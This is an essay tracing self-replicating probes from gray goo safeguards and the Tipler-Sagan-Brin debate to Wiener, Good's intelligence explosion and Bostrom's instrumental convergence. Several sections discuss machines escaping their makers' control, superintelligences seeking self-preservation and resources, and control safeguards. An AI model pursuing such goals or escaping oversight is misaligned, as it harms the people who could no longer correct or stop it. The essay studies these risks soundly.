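It seems more realistic to assume that mutants can still mine. If they also travel no faster than the originals, they might take over the settled interior while the originals keep spreading at the edge. Predation does not clear the Galaxy of probes in any of these models. Replacement would be a serious loss of control for the makers even if the total number of probes hardly changed, because the mutants might no longer recognize an order to stop.

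The same equations apply to the NASA team's predators if they have to reproduce at another star. Predators that depend entirely on their prey tend to leave some alive, because they begin to run out of food before the prey are gone, although chance might eliminate the last few prey in a small population. Predators that can also use rock may eliminate all the prey, but the predators themselves remain afterwards.

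*Lotka-Volterra Models* also advises against the "kill" code that disables badly mutated probes. If a probe's ability to feed depends on recognizing its own kind, one mutation might affect both and produce predators that can live only on the original probes. The population would then oscillate or level off instead of growing exponentially. The advice is for makers who want their probes to spread as widely as possible, and makers who cared more about control might prefer a mutant that can't survive without the originals, because it can't replace them.

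### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a much smaller replicator, a molecule-sized machine that builds things atom by atom. He calculated that if it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, there would be 68 billion after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though they would run out of chemicals long before then. He warned that tough replicators able to live on almost anything might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust in a matter of days. This danger became known as the gray goo problem.

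Gray goo would leave people very little time to respond, even though every replicator would be within reach. Growing from one tonne to a trillion tonnes, very roughly the dry weight of everything alive, takes 40 doublings, or about eleven hours at Drexler's rate. Heat would probably slow this growth a great deal. In 2000 Freitas calculated that replicators that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the living world. Faster replicators would give off more heat, which would make them easier to detect.

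Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he had never used the name "gray goo". In a paper that year, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers had no need for free-roaming replicators. Fixed factories full of molecular machinery could be just as productive, without being able to move about, use natural resources or gradually mutate. They argued that a dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build and that there would be little incentive to try. They still wanted to prohibit anything that resembled one, but they were more worried about other weapons that molecular manufacturing would make possible. Their argument makes an accident look unlikely, but it is less reassuring about people who would release such a replicator on purpose.

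The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, had already drawn up safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. These rule out artificial replicators that can reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can comply by making replicators depend on an artificial "vitamin", a substance or part that the replicators can't make or find. The guidelines also recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. Freitas and Merkle quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the principle behind this: "Error tolerance is the root of all evolvability." Encryption would fix the main weakness of the generation counter, because an error that damaged the counter would also ruin the instructions for reproduction.

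Biologists have tried something similar with plants. In one design that Freitas and Merkle describe, a tobacco plant has a gene that stops its seeds from germinating and a second gene that suppresses the first. The plant can still reproduce by itself, but if it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds can't germinate. Earlier attempts to keep modified crops from spreading their genes had limited success.

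Freitas and Merkle consider a replicator "inherently safe" if people can physically separate it from something it needs, such as information or "vitamin parts", which it cannot make itself. In their "broadcast architecture", the machines contain no blueprint and follow instructions sent from outside, so they stop reproducing when the broadcast stops. Freitas and Merkle wanted the law to prohibit replicators that were not inherently safe.

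An interstellar probe could hardly meet that standard and still spread without limit, because unlimited spread requires complete closure, which the safeguards against gray goo remove. Broadcasting the plans from home is not quite as absurd as it sounds. At 1,000 bits per second, sending the contents of one of REPRO's Caches would take 285 years, less time than SEED needs to build its factory. But a probe that could record the broadcast would soon have its own copy of the plans.

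Vitamins look more promising. A probe that depends on chips from home stops expanding when they run out, and no copying error will produce more of them. The makers would have to accept that limit on expansion, and they would have to be right that the probe couldn't learn to make chips itself. If the probe is a universal constructor, it lacks only a description of a chip plant, and a machine that could invent concepts and write its own programs might be able to work one out.

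## Would anyone release one? Tipler, Sagan and the deadly probes

A civilization that fears losing control of a self-replicating probe can choose not to launch it. In the early 1980s, scientists debating whether extraterrestrials exist argued about whether every civilization in the Galaxy could have made that choice. Frank Tipler argued that extraterrestrials don't exist, because if they did, their probes would be here. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that sensible civilizations would never build such probes. David Brin considered the possibility that one civilization had built them and the probes had killed everyone else.

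### Hart's colonists and Tipler's machines

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart began with what he called Fact A, that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth now. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, lists four possible explanations: interstellar travel is impossible, extraterrestrials choose not to explore, they have not arrived yet, or they visited in the past. Hart accepted none of these and concluded that nobody else lives in the Galaxy.

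His case was strongest against the idea that nobody had had time to arrive. Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* describes his scenario, in which colonists travel at a tenth of the speed of light, settle, and send out more ships. They could cross the Galaxy, which is more than ten billion years old, in 650,000 years, or in two million if each colony needed time to establish itself.

Hart's argument depends on people who are willing to spend their lives aboard starships. Tipler replaced them with machines in a paper published in 1980. Tipler (1981), in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the paper's Catalan translation, reasons in five steps:

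1. Any species that can communicate between the stars by radio will soon be able to build a universal constructor with roughly human intelligence.
2. It will launch at least one in a probe.
3. One successful probe is enough for its descendants to reach every star in the Galaxy in less than 300 million years.
4. No such probe is in the solar system.
5. So there is no such species in the Galaxy except us.

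For the first step, Tipler assumed that human history is typical. People began developing rockets about 600 years before anyone suspected that radio waves existed, so he thought a species with radio would have rockets too. It would also need advanced computers, and computer experts expected intelligent self-replicating machines within a century.

When Tipler published a short version in *Physics Today*, readers sent in letters, and the magazine printed a selection in March 1982 under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. In it, Preuss and Bolin were pleased that someone had challenged Sagan's confidence that the universe is full of civilizations. The physicist Jonathan Katz was less impressed. He wrote that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that turned rocks into rockets, and that anyone making a 100-year forecast won't be around to be proven wrong.

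The third step is easier to check. Suppose the stars are 5 light-years apart. A probe moving at 5 percent of the speed of light takes 100 years to reach the next star and, Tipler assumed, another 100 to copy itself. The frontier therefore advances at

$$\frac{5 \text{ light-years}}{100 + 100 \text{ years}} = 0.025 \text{ light-years per year},$$

and crosses 100,000 light-years in 4 million years. With the rockets of 1980, which Tipler thought could reach 0.03 percent of the speed of light, the crossing takes about 300 million. The death of the makers would not stop the probes, so even a short-lived civilization could fill the Galaxy if it lasted long enough to launch one.

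Much more of the dispute concerned the second step. Tipler estimated that a slow first probe would cost less than a billion dollars. Launching three would make success very likely and cost about a tenth as much as the Apollo programme, and their descendants could build faster probes from materials at other stars. He also thought that almost any reason to send radio signals was a reason to send probes, because the senders wouldn't have to guess which frequency another civilization was listening to. As a last resort, he suggested, a probe could put a thousand-mile-long "Drink Coca-Cola" sign into orbit around the other civilization's planet.

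Frank Drake, a pioneer of the radio searches, objected in his letter to *Physics Today* that Tipler was treating the possible as inevitable. Drake argued that a probe fast enough to produce results in about a century would take as much energy as the United States produced in 100 years, and he expected people to use that energy on their own planet. Tipler answered that Drake had overestimated the energy needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

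Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, raised an objection that would apply even if rockets were cheaper. He could easily believe that the chance of a species paying 30 billion dollars for results 10,000 years later was less than one in ten billion. If so, every habitable planet in the Galaxy might have produced an intelligent species without any of them launching a probe. Tipler's later paper *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) assumes instead that an intelligent species will inevitably expand beyond its planet and never stop.

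By Tipler's count, about 100 billion star systems are old enough to have produced a communicating species, and none has sent a probe here. He concluded that the chance of such a species arising in any one system is at most about one in 100 billion. If Gerver's objection is right, that figure limits how often species launch probes but is very little evidence of how often such species arise.

In 1981 Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler's argument when he ended the following year's funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

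### Too dangerous to build

Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 with "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". According to Centauri Dreams, they argued that self-replicating probes would by now have begun to consume a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials, and that nobody could have overlooked them.

A rough calculation with Tipler's own figures shows why. Suppose a 1,000-tonne probe reaches the asteroid belt, and it and all its copies keep copying themselves every 100 years. The belt's mass is about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ kg, or $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ times the probe's. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 51, so if the probes could use all the material, they would consume the belt in 51 doublings, or 5,100 years. That is a tiny fraction of the 4 million years it takes to cross the Galaxy. Such probes would have stripped nearly every system soon after reaching it, but the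 asteroid belt is still here.

Sagan and Newman thought that other civilizations had foreseen the danger of self-replicating probes and decided that building them would be suicidal. A mutated probe might return and destroy its makers, or exceed the limit on its reproduction and turn the whole Galaxy into copies of itself.

But the calculation applies only to probes that never stop copying themselves, and Tipler intended his to make a set number of copies and then explore. The absence of damage is good evidence that no runaway probe has been through the solar system, but much weaker evidence against probes whose limits worked. So Sagan and Newman also had to argue that no civilization would trust such a limit.

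The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had already made a similar argument in a letter dated May 1981. He wrote that a machine altered by radiation might return home with "a suicidal plan to destroy the biosphere", and that a society able to plan research over 1,000 years would surely think of this. But he didn't expect such a society to give up probes altogether. It might keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years), and the Galaxy might contain thousands of such "spheres of self-interest" without much overlap.

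Benford's compromise makes restraint more plausible, because a civilization can have most of the benefits without unlimited growth. But it may not explain why we see nothing. If each sphere is 300 parsecs in radius, or about 2,000 light-years across, the combined area of about 2,500 spheres would equal that of the Galaxy's disc. If there were thousands, Earth would probably be inside one. The explanation works better if there are only a few hundred, or if the probes are inconspicuous.

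### Tipler's safeguards

Tipler had answered the fear of losing control in his 1980 paper, three years before Sagan and Newman published their reply. He accepted that a copying error might omit the program that kept a probe under control, but suggested three reasons why this needn't stop anyone from launching one.

Makers could build the control program so deeply into the rest of the probe that a copy without it would not work. The guidelines against gray goo later used the same idea when they recommended encrypting a replicator's blueprint. This protects well against drift but not against a wrong purpose, because the mistake would be copied perfectly. The NASA team's doubt about rules spread throughout a clever machine also applies here.

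The makers could also have the probes establish colonies of the makers' species, and the colonists would destroy any probe that escaped control. This would work only if the colonists noticed the escape in time, defeated the probe, and stayed on good terms with their home world for millions of years.

Tipler's last reason is that the makers might not mind. He argues that a von Neumann machine of human intelligence would be a person made of metal, and that a civilization that had outgrown racism might recognize its right to freedom and regard it as an heir. This may be a reasonable moral view, but it doesn't make anyone safer. It is also hard to reconcile with the first safeguard, because a maker who believes the machines have a right to freedom shouldn't build obedience into every part of them.

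Keith Wiley took Tipler's side in his 2011 review, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. He saw a "biological bias" in people who accept intelligent machines for the sake of argument and then worry about faults that only a stupid machine would have. He argued that a brilliant probe would recognize when one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. If we can't imagine a group of wise and brilliant humans turning into a cancer as they explore the Galaxy, he wrote, we should also dismiss the idea that probes would.

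The test assumes its answer by making the explorers wise. Brilliant people have often fought over territory, and human colonies have broken with the countries that founded them. Intelligence would help a probe detect a damaged copy, but whether it acted on that would depend on its goals. Wiley also set aside the case of a civilization that deliberately releases a destructive probe, because neither Tipler nor Sagan had it in mind, although Brin did.

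### Every civilization, for as long as it lasts

Even if the probes are as dangerous as Sagan and Newman believed, their explanation works only if every civilization able to build them has refrained from doing so for as long as it lasted. Prudent governments aren't enough, because one group with one probe could defeat the explanation, and Tipler expected at least some groups within a species to try to expand into the Galaxy.

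A civilization also does little to protect itself by not releasing probes, since a runaway released by somebody 1,000 light-years away will reach it anyway. Fear of this might even be a reason to launch. Tipler suggested that a species which despised strangers might colonize the Galaxy with its own machines so that the strangers couldn't. A civilization could therefore agree with Sagan and Newman about the danger and still send out probes to guard against everyone else's.

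Careful civilizations would struggle to stop careless ones from building probes, because a warning takes 1,000 years to travel 1,000 light-years and would arrive long after the launch. To prevent a launch, they would need something already in place near every civilization that might attempt one, which would probably mean a network of self-replicating probes.

Sagan and Newman's position is more plausible if reckless civilizations have their accidents at home. Benford expected self-reproducing machines to cause trouble on Earth in the 21st century, well before anyone could send them to the stars. A civilization that survived such an accident would be warier afterwards, and one that didn't survive could no longer launch anything. Accidents at home could therefore stop many careless civilizations from releasing dangerous probes, but they wouldn't stop one that was technically careful and wanted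 the Galaxy for itself.

Wiley called the prudence argument "voluntary refrainment". He complained that one exchange from thirty years earlier had nearly driven self-replicating probes out of the literature, because later models of galactic exploration left them out and cited it as the reason. To show how much this omitted, he estimated how many probes should have reached each star:

$$N_r = N_s \cdot f_r \cdot n_r \cdot G_r.$$

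Here $N_s$ is the number of societies that have ever existed, counting colonies separately, $f_r$ is the fraction that send probes, $n_r$ is the number of missions each of those societies sends, and $G_r$ is the fraction of the Galaxy that each mission reaches. Wiley's lowest values are 100,000 societies, one in ten of which sends a single mission that reaches 1 percent of the Galaxy. These values give 100 probes in the solar system, and his highest values give 100 billion.

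The result depends heavily on the disputed value of $f_r$. If one society in a million sends probes, Wiley's other low values give a thousandth of a probe per star, and we should expect an empty solar system. Wiley's estimate shows how rare launches must be if societies are common, but it doesn't rule out that they are that rare.

### Brin's deadly probes

*The 'Great Silence'* (Brin, 1983), a survey of explanations for the silence, considers two kinds of self-replicating robot. Friendly ones would find other civilizations and help them last, which would make the silence harder to explain. *Deadly probes* could explain it with a single launch. If one species in 10,000 were paranoid or hated outsiders, its machines might destroy all other civilizations, each soon after it discovered radio.

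In David Brin's *Xenology*, a popular account, a civilization lets something like Saberhagen's berserkers loose by accident rather than out of hostility. Both versions of the proposal became known as the deadly probes or berserker hypothesis.

Other explanations of the silence usually assume that something is rare or difficult, such as habitable planets, intelligence or interstellar travel. If deadly probes explain the silence, all of these can be common. The hypothesis also doesn't require different species to think alike. Brin used the term *non-exclusiveness* for the general rule that diversity will prevail unless something enforces conformity. In 2026 Centauri Dreams was still applying the rule to self-replicating probes.

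| | Are there other civilizations? | Why do we hear nothing? | What would count strongly against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipler | None in the Galaxy | There is nobody to hear | A signal from anyone |
| Sagan and Newman | Possibly many | We haven't searched enough, and nobody builds the probes | A self-replicating probe |
| Brin's deadly probes | Only young or silent ones | Machines destroy the others | A civilization that has broadcast safely for thousands of years |

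The survival of life on Earth is an obvious difficulty for the deadly probe hypothesis. Life has existed here for more than 3 billion years, and even Tipler's slow probes could have crossed the Galaxy ten times in that time. Machines that killed everything alive, as Saberhagen's do, should have sterilized the planet long ago. Brin raised the faint possibility that aliens were involved in the mass extinctions, but life recovered every time. This evidence calls for a little caution because, if such machines existed, only the inhabitants of a planet they had missed could consider it. Still, the hypothesis fits the evidence much better if the probes ignore microbes and forests and attack only when they detect technology.

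Radio is the natural trigger for a deadly probe. If the nearest one is $d$ light-years away and travels at a tenth of the speed of light, a broadcast reaches it after $d$ years and it takes another $10d$ years to arrive. The attack therefore comes $11d$ years after the first broadcast. People have been broadcasting for about a century, so only a probe within about 9 light-years could have reached us by now. Our survival is evidence against probes in the solar system or at the nearest few stars, but hardly any evidence about the rest of the Galaxy.

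But the machines also have to arrive before their victims spread to other stars. Tipler expected a species to build its own probes about a century after it discovered radio. To be sure of reaching every such species in time, there would have to be a deadly probe within 9 light-years of each one, including us, and we should have been attacked already. Wiley allows 200 to 500 years for a technological society to develop self-replicating probes. With 500 years, the machines could be 45 light-years away and still arrive in time. The hypothesis is therefore still tenable if civilizations develop more slowly than Tipler thought, but it becomes harder to defend with every century that passes without an attack.

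### Has anyone looked?

A deadly probe would also have to avoid notice. Probes that copied themselves without limit would have consumed the asteroid belt, so deadly ones must tightly limit their copying but not their killing. A competent designer could program them this way, so a deliberate weapon is more likely than a probe whose programming has broken down at random.

Tipler's argument also requires that the solar system contain no probes, and nobody has established that either. Sagan and Newman remarked that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence", as quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*. Gregory Matloff, whose 2022 paper on such probes is the subject of that article, points out that people have examined only two of the roughly 100 million objects in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune.

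The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon to a resolution of half a metre, and nobody has found an extraterrestrial artefact there. According to Ellery, finding human-sized objects on the roughly 10,000 candidate carbon-rich asteroids would require images with a resolution of 10 centimetres. Even Freitas, who had designed a self-replicating probe himself, rejected the inference that extraterrestrials don't exist because we have seen no sign of them. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) calls this inference a "sophism".

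Tipler had answers to some of these objections. He thought a probe working in the asteroid belt would give off detectable heat, and he put the chance that one had first arrived in the past 20 years at about one in a billion. But he admitted that sufficiently advanced visitors could hide if they wanted to.

In his reassessment, Ellery sides firmly with Tipler. Sagan had argued from the Copernican principle, the idea that there is nothing special about humans, that others like us probably exist. Ellery uses the same principle to argue the opposite. Humans are now developing self-replicating machines, and his own group has 3D-printed an electric motor of a kind that might eventually be made from lunar or asteroid materials. If we are typical, he argues, other technological species would have developed such machines too. Since there is no sign of the machines, he concludes that those species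 don't exist.

Two things weaken this conclusion. First, Ellery himself says that nobody has mapped the solar system well enough to exclude probes, and he recommends searching the asteroids for traces of old mining, such as unusual amounts of certain clays. Second, if human engineers are typical, engineers elsewhere are cautious too. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery says that people ask him about uncontrolled replication more than anything else, and that he designed his telomere-like limit partly to show that engineers were working on it. He modelled it on human cells, which divide 40 to 60 times. If each generation of probes travels 5 light-years, 60 generations get no farther than 300 light-years from home. If other civilizations used similar limits, the Galaxy might contain a great many probes and most solar systems would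 still be untouched.

A search of the asteroids could support some versions of the deadly probes hypothesis, and a signal from an old civilization would count heavily against it. The silence alone is no reason to prefer it to Tipler's conclusion, because both predict silence and Tipler's doesn't require hidden machines. The hypothesis is consistent, but at present there is no positive evidence for it.

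### When one release is enough

Tipler, Sagan and Brin disagreed about nearly everything else, but they all accepted that one release could affect the whole Galaxy. The consequences of that assumption don't depend on whether extraterrestrials exist. If $n$ actors each have a probability $p$ of releasing a self-replicating probe, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one release is

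$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 100 actors each have a 1 percent chance of releasing a probe, the chance that all of them refrain is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one release is about 63 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, each actor's chance would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

More time makes a release more likely, just as more actors do. If the 1 percent applies to each century instead of to an actor's whole history, the chance that nobody has released a probe after ten centuries is about 1 in 23,000. This is why it matters so much that Sagan and Newman's civilizations have to refrain permanently.

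We can also use the formula to work backwards from the silence to the probability of a launch. If a million civilizations could have launched a probe, and each had more than about a 3 in a million chance of doing so, the chance that none did is below 5 percent. Someone who believes in a million such civilizations therefore has to believe that launches are extremely rare, that the probes don't get far, or that we haven't noticed them.

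A release leads to a lasting expansion only if the probe keeps reproducing. If only one probe in 100 does, each actor's 1 percent chance of a release becomes a 0.01 percent chance of a lasting expansion, and the chance that at least one of 100 actors starts one falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. Worn-out hardware or a shortage of some element could make that much difference.

The assumption that the actors decide independently is more debatable. If all 100 face the same evidence and always reach the same decision, the chance of a release is 1 percent, the same as for a single actor. Sagan and Newman in effect claimed that the danger is plain enough for everyone who can build the machines to see it. Brin's non-exclusiveness is the claim that they won't all respond the same way. An obvious danger probably makes decisions more alike, but the actors also differ in how much they fear their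 rivals, how well they check their work and what they want the Galaxy to contain.

When the actors differ, the least careful one can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose 99 of them are perfectly safe and the last has a 50 percent chance of releasing a probe. The average chance per actor is only 0.5 percent, half of what it was in the first example, but the overall chance of a release is 50 percent. The other 99 can lower it only by persuading or stopping the last one, and on a single planet they might at least know who that is.

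## From replicator to superintelligence: how the probe entered existential-risk writing

Sagan and Brin worried about civilizations with starships, but other writers had already begun to worry about losing control of stationary machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took his main example from programs that play checkers.

The best checkers programs of the time reviewed their past games and changed the weight they gave to pieces, mobility and other factors. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He meant a limited kind of escape, in which the programmer could no longer predict the machine's moves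 but could still switch it off.

This becomes serious when the machine is fast. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, so the information has to reach them in time for a correction to help. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the brain doesn't receive signals about where the limbs are, so the patient can't stand. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. The owner can switch it off at any time, but he may go bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

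Wiener concluded that if we "cannot efficiently interfere" with a machine once we have started it, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. A wrong purpose is more dangerous when the machine acts too fast for us to correct it. Distance can also prevent correction, even of a slow machine such as Freitas's SEED. Wiener noted that the trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. He didn't apply this to spacecraft. According to *More Recent Developments*, he also suggested that electronic circuits could reproduce themselves, but his warning about control applies even to machines that don't.

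### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, whom the NASA team cited, added the idea of machines that design machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he argued that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

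The better-known version of the argument appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, leaving human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

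The paper's first sentence claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and the paper was not mainly a warning. Good later changed his mind. James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

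Good's argument fills a gap in von Neumann's. A universal constructor needs a longer description to build something more complicated than itself, and an ultraintelligent machine could write that description. This may be why Muehlhauser and Salamon's (2012) survey of the intelligence explosion lists von Neumann's book on self-reproducing automata beside Good's papers as an earlier discussion of the subject.

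An account in Gizmodo calls Good's reasoning a "simple and elegant proof", which is too generous. Suppose the first machine doubles the ability of its designers, and every later machine improves on the one before by half as large a percentage: 100 percent, then 50, then 25. Ability then levels off at

$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1 + 2^{-k}\right) \approx 4.8$$

times where it started. If each machine instead doubles the ability of the last and takes half as long to do it, beginning with a year, there is no limit to what happens within two years. Good's argument doesn't tell us which of these is closer to the truth. It depends on how quickly better designs become harder to find.

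### Where the two lines met

In Tipler's argument and in the NASA study, machine intelligence mattered mostly because the machines needed it to do their work. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was more interested in the minds than in the vehicles. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help, and would succeed humanity as its descendants. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", a short essay from the early 1990s, he described these machines spreading from Earth and turning the matter they reached into computers.

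Moravec looked forward to machines that would improve themselves, leave their makers behind and convert the universe to their own uses. Like Tipler, he thought of them as our heirs, so he had little reason to want them recalled. Later writers feared nearly the same future. They differed from him mainly over whether we would be glad to see the machines' goals carried out.

The chapter on dangers in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* also warns about replicators and thinking machines together, though people mostly remember it for gray goo. He expected automated engineering to speed up the design of molecular machinery, so each technology would bring the other closer.

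Many of these readers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In the 1990s they argued on the email list of the magazine *Extropy*, which had reprinted Moravec's essay, and met at Foresight Institute events. Regulars on the list included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky.

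The literature on probes had reached this group by 2002. In *Existential Risks*, published that year, Bostrom cites Freitas's paper on REPRO, Brin's survey of the silence, a book by Tipler and John Barrow, and two books by Moravec. He thanks Freitas and Hanson for their comments, as well as Brian Atkins, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky in 2000 to work on advanced AI. Bostrom had presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight gathering in April 2001.

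### Two separate risks in 2002

With all these sources in front of him, Bostrom kept self-replicating probes and hostile superintelligence apart. He put them in different categories of disaster.

Bostrom listed superintelligence among the "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. The makers of the first superintelligence might give it a goal that leads it to destroy humanity, perhaps because they mistook a means for an end. In his example, somebody asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example doesn't involve an interstellar probe. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, though only as a basis for discussion, and put superintelligence fourth. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, to release something like gray goo, came first.

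He also thought it would be good to have superintelligence early, because it could help people deal with nanotechnology and other dangers, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Good held a similar view in 1965.

Bostrom discusses probes under "whimpers", his term for scenarios in which a highly advanced civilization slowly loses everything worth having. He took the probe scenario from Hanson's 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons", in which colonists race one another for unclaimed stars. Those who stop to enjoy what they have fall behind, so selection favours those who put everything into further probes, whatever the colonists originally wanted.

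A small difference in how many probes each line of colonists launches is enough for one line to far outnumber another. Suppose one line launches ten probes from each system, and another launches five and uses the remaining material for cities, art and children. If every probe finds an empty system, then after ten generations the first line has $10^{10}$ probes in its newest generation and the second has $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. There would soon be too few empty systems for both lines to keep expanding at these rates, and most would go to the line with more probes.

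The loss of control comes from uncontrolled growth together with something like drift, except that competition drives the selection. This can happen even if none of the colonists is hostile, stupid or very intelligent. Bostrom warned that such a race, once begun, "could prove difficult or impossible to halt", and that the only feasible way to avoid the outcome might be never to let the race start. His 2002 warning about an irreversible departure into space concerned a race between replicators, not a rogue AI.

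Bostrom (2006) was still describing probes this way four years later. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, his article for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine, mentions self-replicating probes that would use up the cosmos "to no other purpose than to make more copies of themselves". The magazine's editors gave the passage the heading "Invasion of the robotic probes".

Like the probes Sagan and Newman discussed, these consume whatever they find. But Sagan and Newman worried mainly about what the probes would do to their makers and to other civilizations. Bostrom's objection would hold even if the universe were otherwise empty, because the universe could have been made into something good.

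### The probe becomes a tool

By 2012 the two risks had merged. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two claims about what an extremely intelligent machine would do. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence could care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. They include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

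Bostrom lists von Neumann probes among the technologies that a superintelligence without serious rivals would find useful. With "a single successful self-reproducing probe", it could gradually colonize much of the observable universe, as long as nobody else was there. Its machinery would fill a sphere centred on Earth and growing at some fraction of the speed of light.

Tipler had argued that extraterrestrials would surely have sent a probe because doing so would take so few resources. Bostrom uses the same premise to answer the objection that a machine with a modest goal would have no reason to bother with other stars. If resources take almost no effort to acquire, they are worth having even if they help only a little. A superintelligence whose goals concerned only its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build better defences, or computers to work out how to manage the planet.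 One told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there were 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the machine would go on checking if the alternative was worth nothing.

The paperclip example depends heavily on how the designers state the goal. Bostrom assumes a machine that maximizes the expected value of its goal and faces no relevant penalty for checking again whether it has met that goal. If it stopped once it was 99.99 percent sure, or if using extra material counted against it, the argument for expansion would fail. The example does show that a machine with a small goal can still have large effects.

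Impatience might also keep a superintelligence at home. Suppose a probe costs $C$ to launch and brings in resources worth $V$ after $\tau$ years, and the machine discounts the future at a rate $r$ per year. Launching at time $T$ is worthwhile if

$$V e^{-r(T+\tau)} > C e^{-rT}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad V e^{-r\tau} > C.$$

The launch date $T$ cancels, which is essentially Bostrom's point in a footnote: if expansion is worthwhile now, discounting gives no reason to stop later. But the delay $\tau$ remains. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year and a delay of 100 years, the resources have to be worth about 148 times the cost of the probe. With a delay of 1,000 years the figure is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and a machine with that discount rate would never start. The argument therefore applies best to machines with low discount rates.

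The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* raises a more general objection. It uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. Gallow finds that such an agent would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but he finds no tendency to acquire resources as such. This weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead to probes. But Bostrom's argument is about actions that put an agent in a better position for later ones. Gallow's models leave out much of what makes resources useful in that way, and keeping choices open often requires resources. Engineers also don't choose a machine's goals at random. Those goals may be more ambitious than random ones, because people build machines to get things done, or safer, because people choose them with care.

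Sagan and Bostrom disagree most sharply about how intelligence affects the risk. Sagan and Newman expected any species clever enough to build the probes to see the danger and refrain. On Bostrom's account, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that probes would serve its goals. Both can be right, because Sagan's argument concerns makers who would lose what they value if the probes replicated out of control, while Bostrom's concerns a superintelligence that would gain and the people harmed would have no say.

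Bostrom's superintelligence doesn't resemble Saberhagen's berserkers much either, since it has no special interest in killing. The Singularity Institute made this point in a summary of its work, dismissing the resentful robot rebellion as science fiction. It thought the more plausible danger was that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live.

A superintelligence would face some of the old control problems too. Over millions of years of copying, its probes could drift from its goals and become runaways, just as a species' probes could. Bostrom observes that a superintelligence unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make a break-up worse. He doesn't apply this to probes, but a fleet scattered over thousands of light-years seems a good example. A superintelligence therefore has some reason to build few probes, or to copy them very accurately.

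### How far the tool could reach

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, asked how much such an expansion would cost. Their paper "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013) is about an ordinary civilization with very good automation, not a rogue AI. Its plan has four stages:

1. Robots mine Mercury and build solar collectors from the material. The collectors power more mining, so the work grows exponentially, and the planet is gone in about 31 years.
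2. The collectors form a swarm around the Sun and capture much of its light.
3. Launchers use this energy to fire probes directly at other galaxies, so a probe needs fuel only to slow down.
4. On arrival, a replicator weighing about 30 grams builds what it needs to spread through the galaxy.

The launches would use about as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours, which explains the paper's title. In that time the swarm would collect about $8 \times 10^{30}$ joules, or nearly 14 billion years of humanity's present energy use.

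| Speed of the probes | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50 percent of the speed of light | 116 million |
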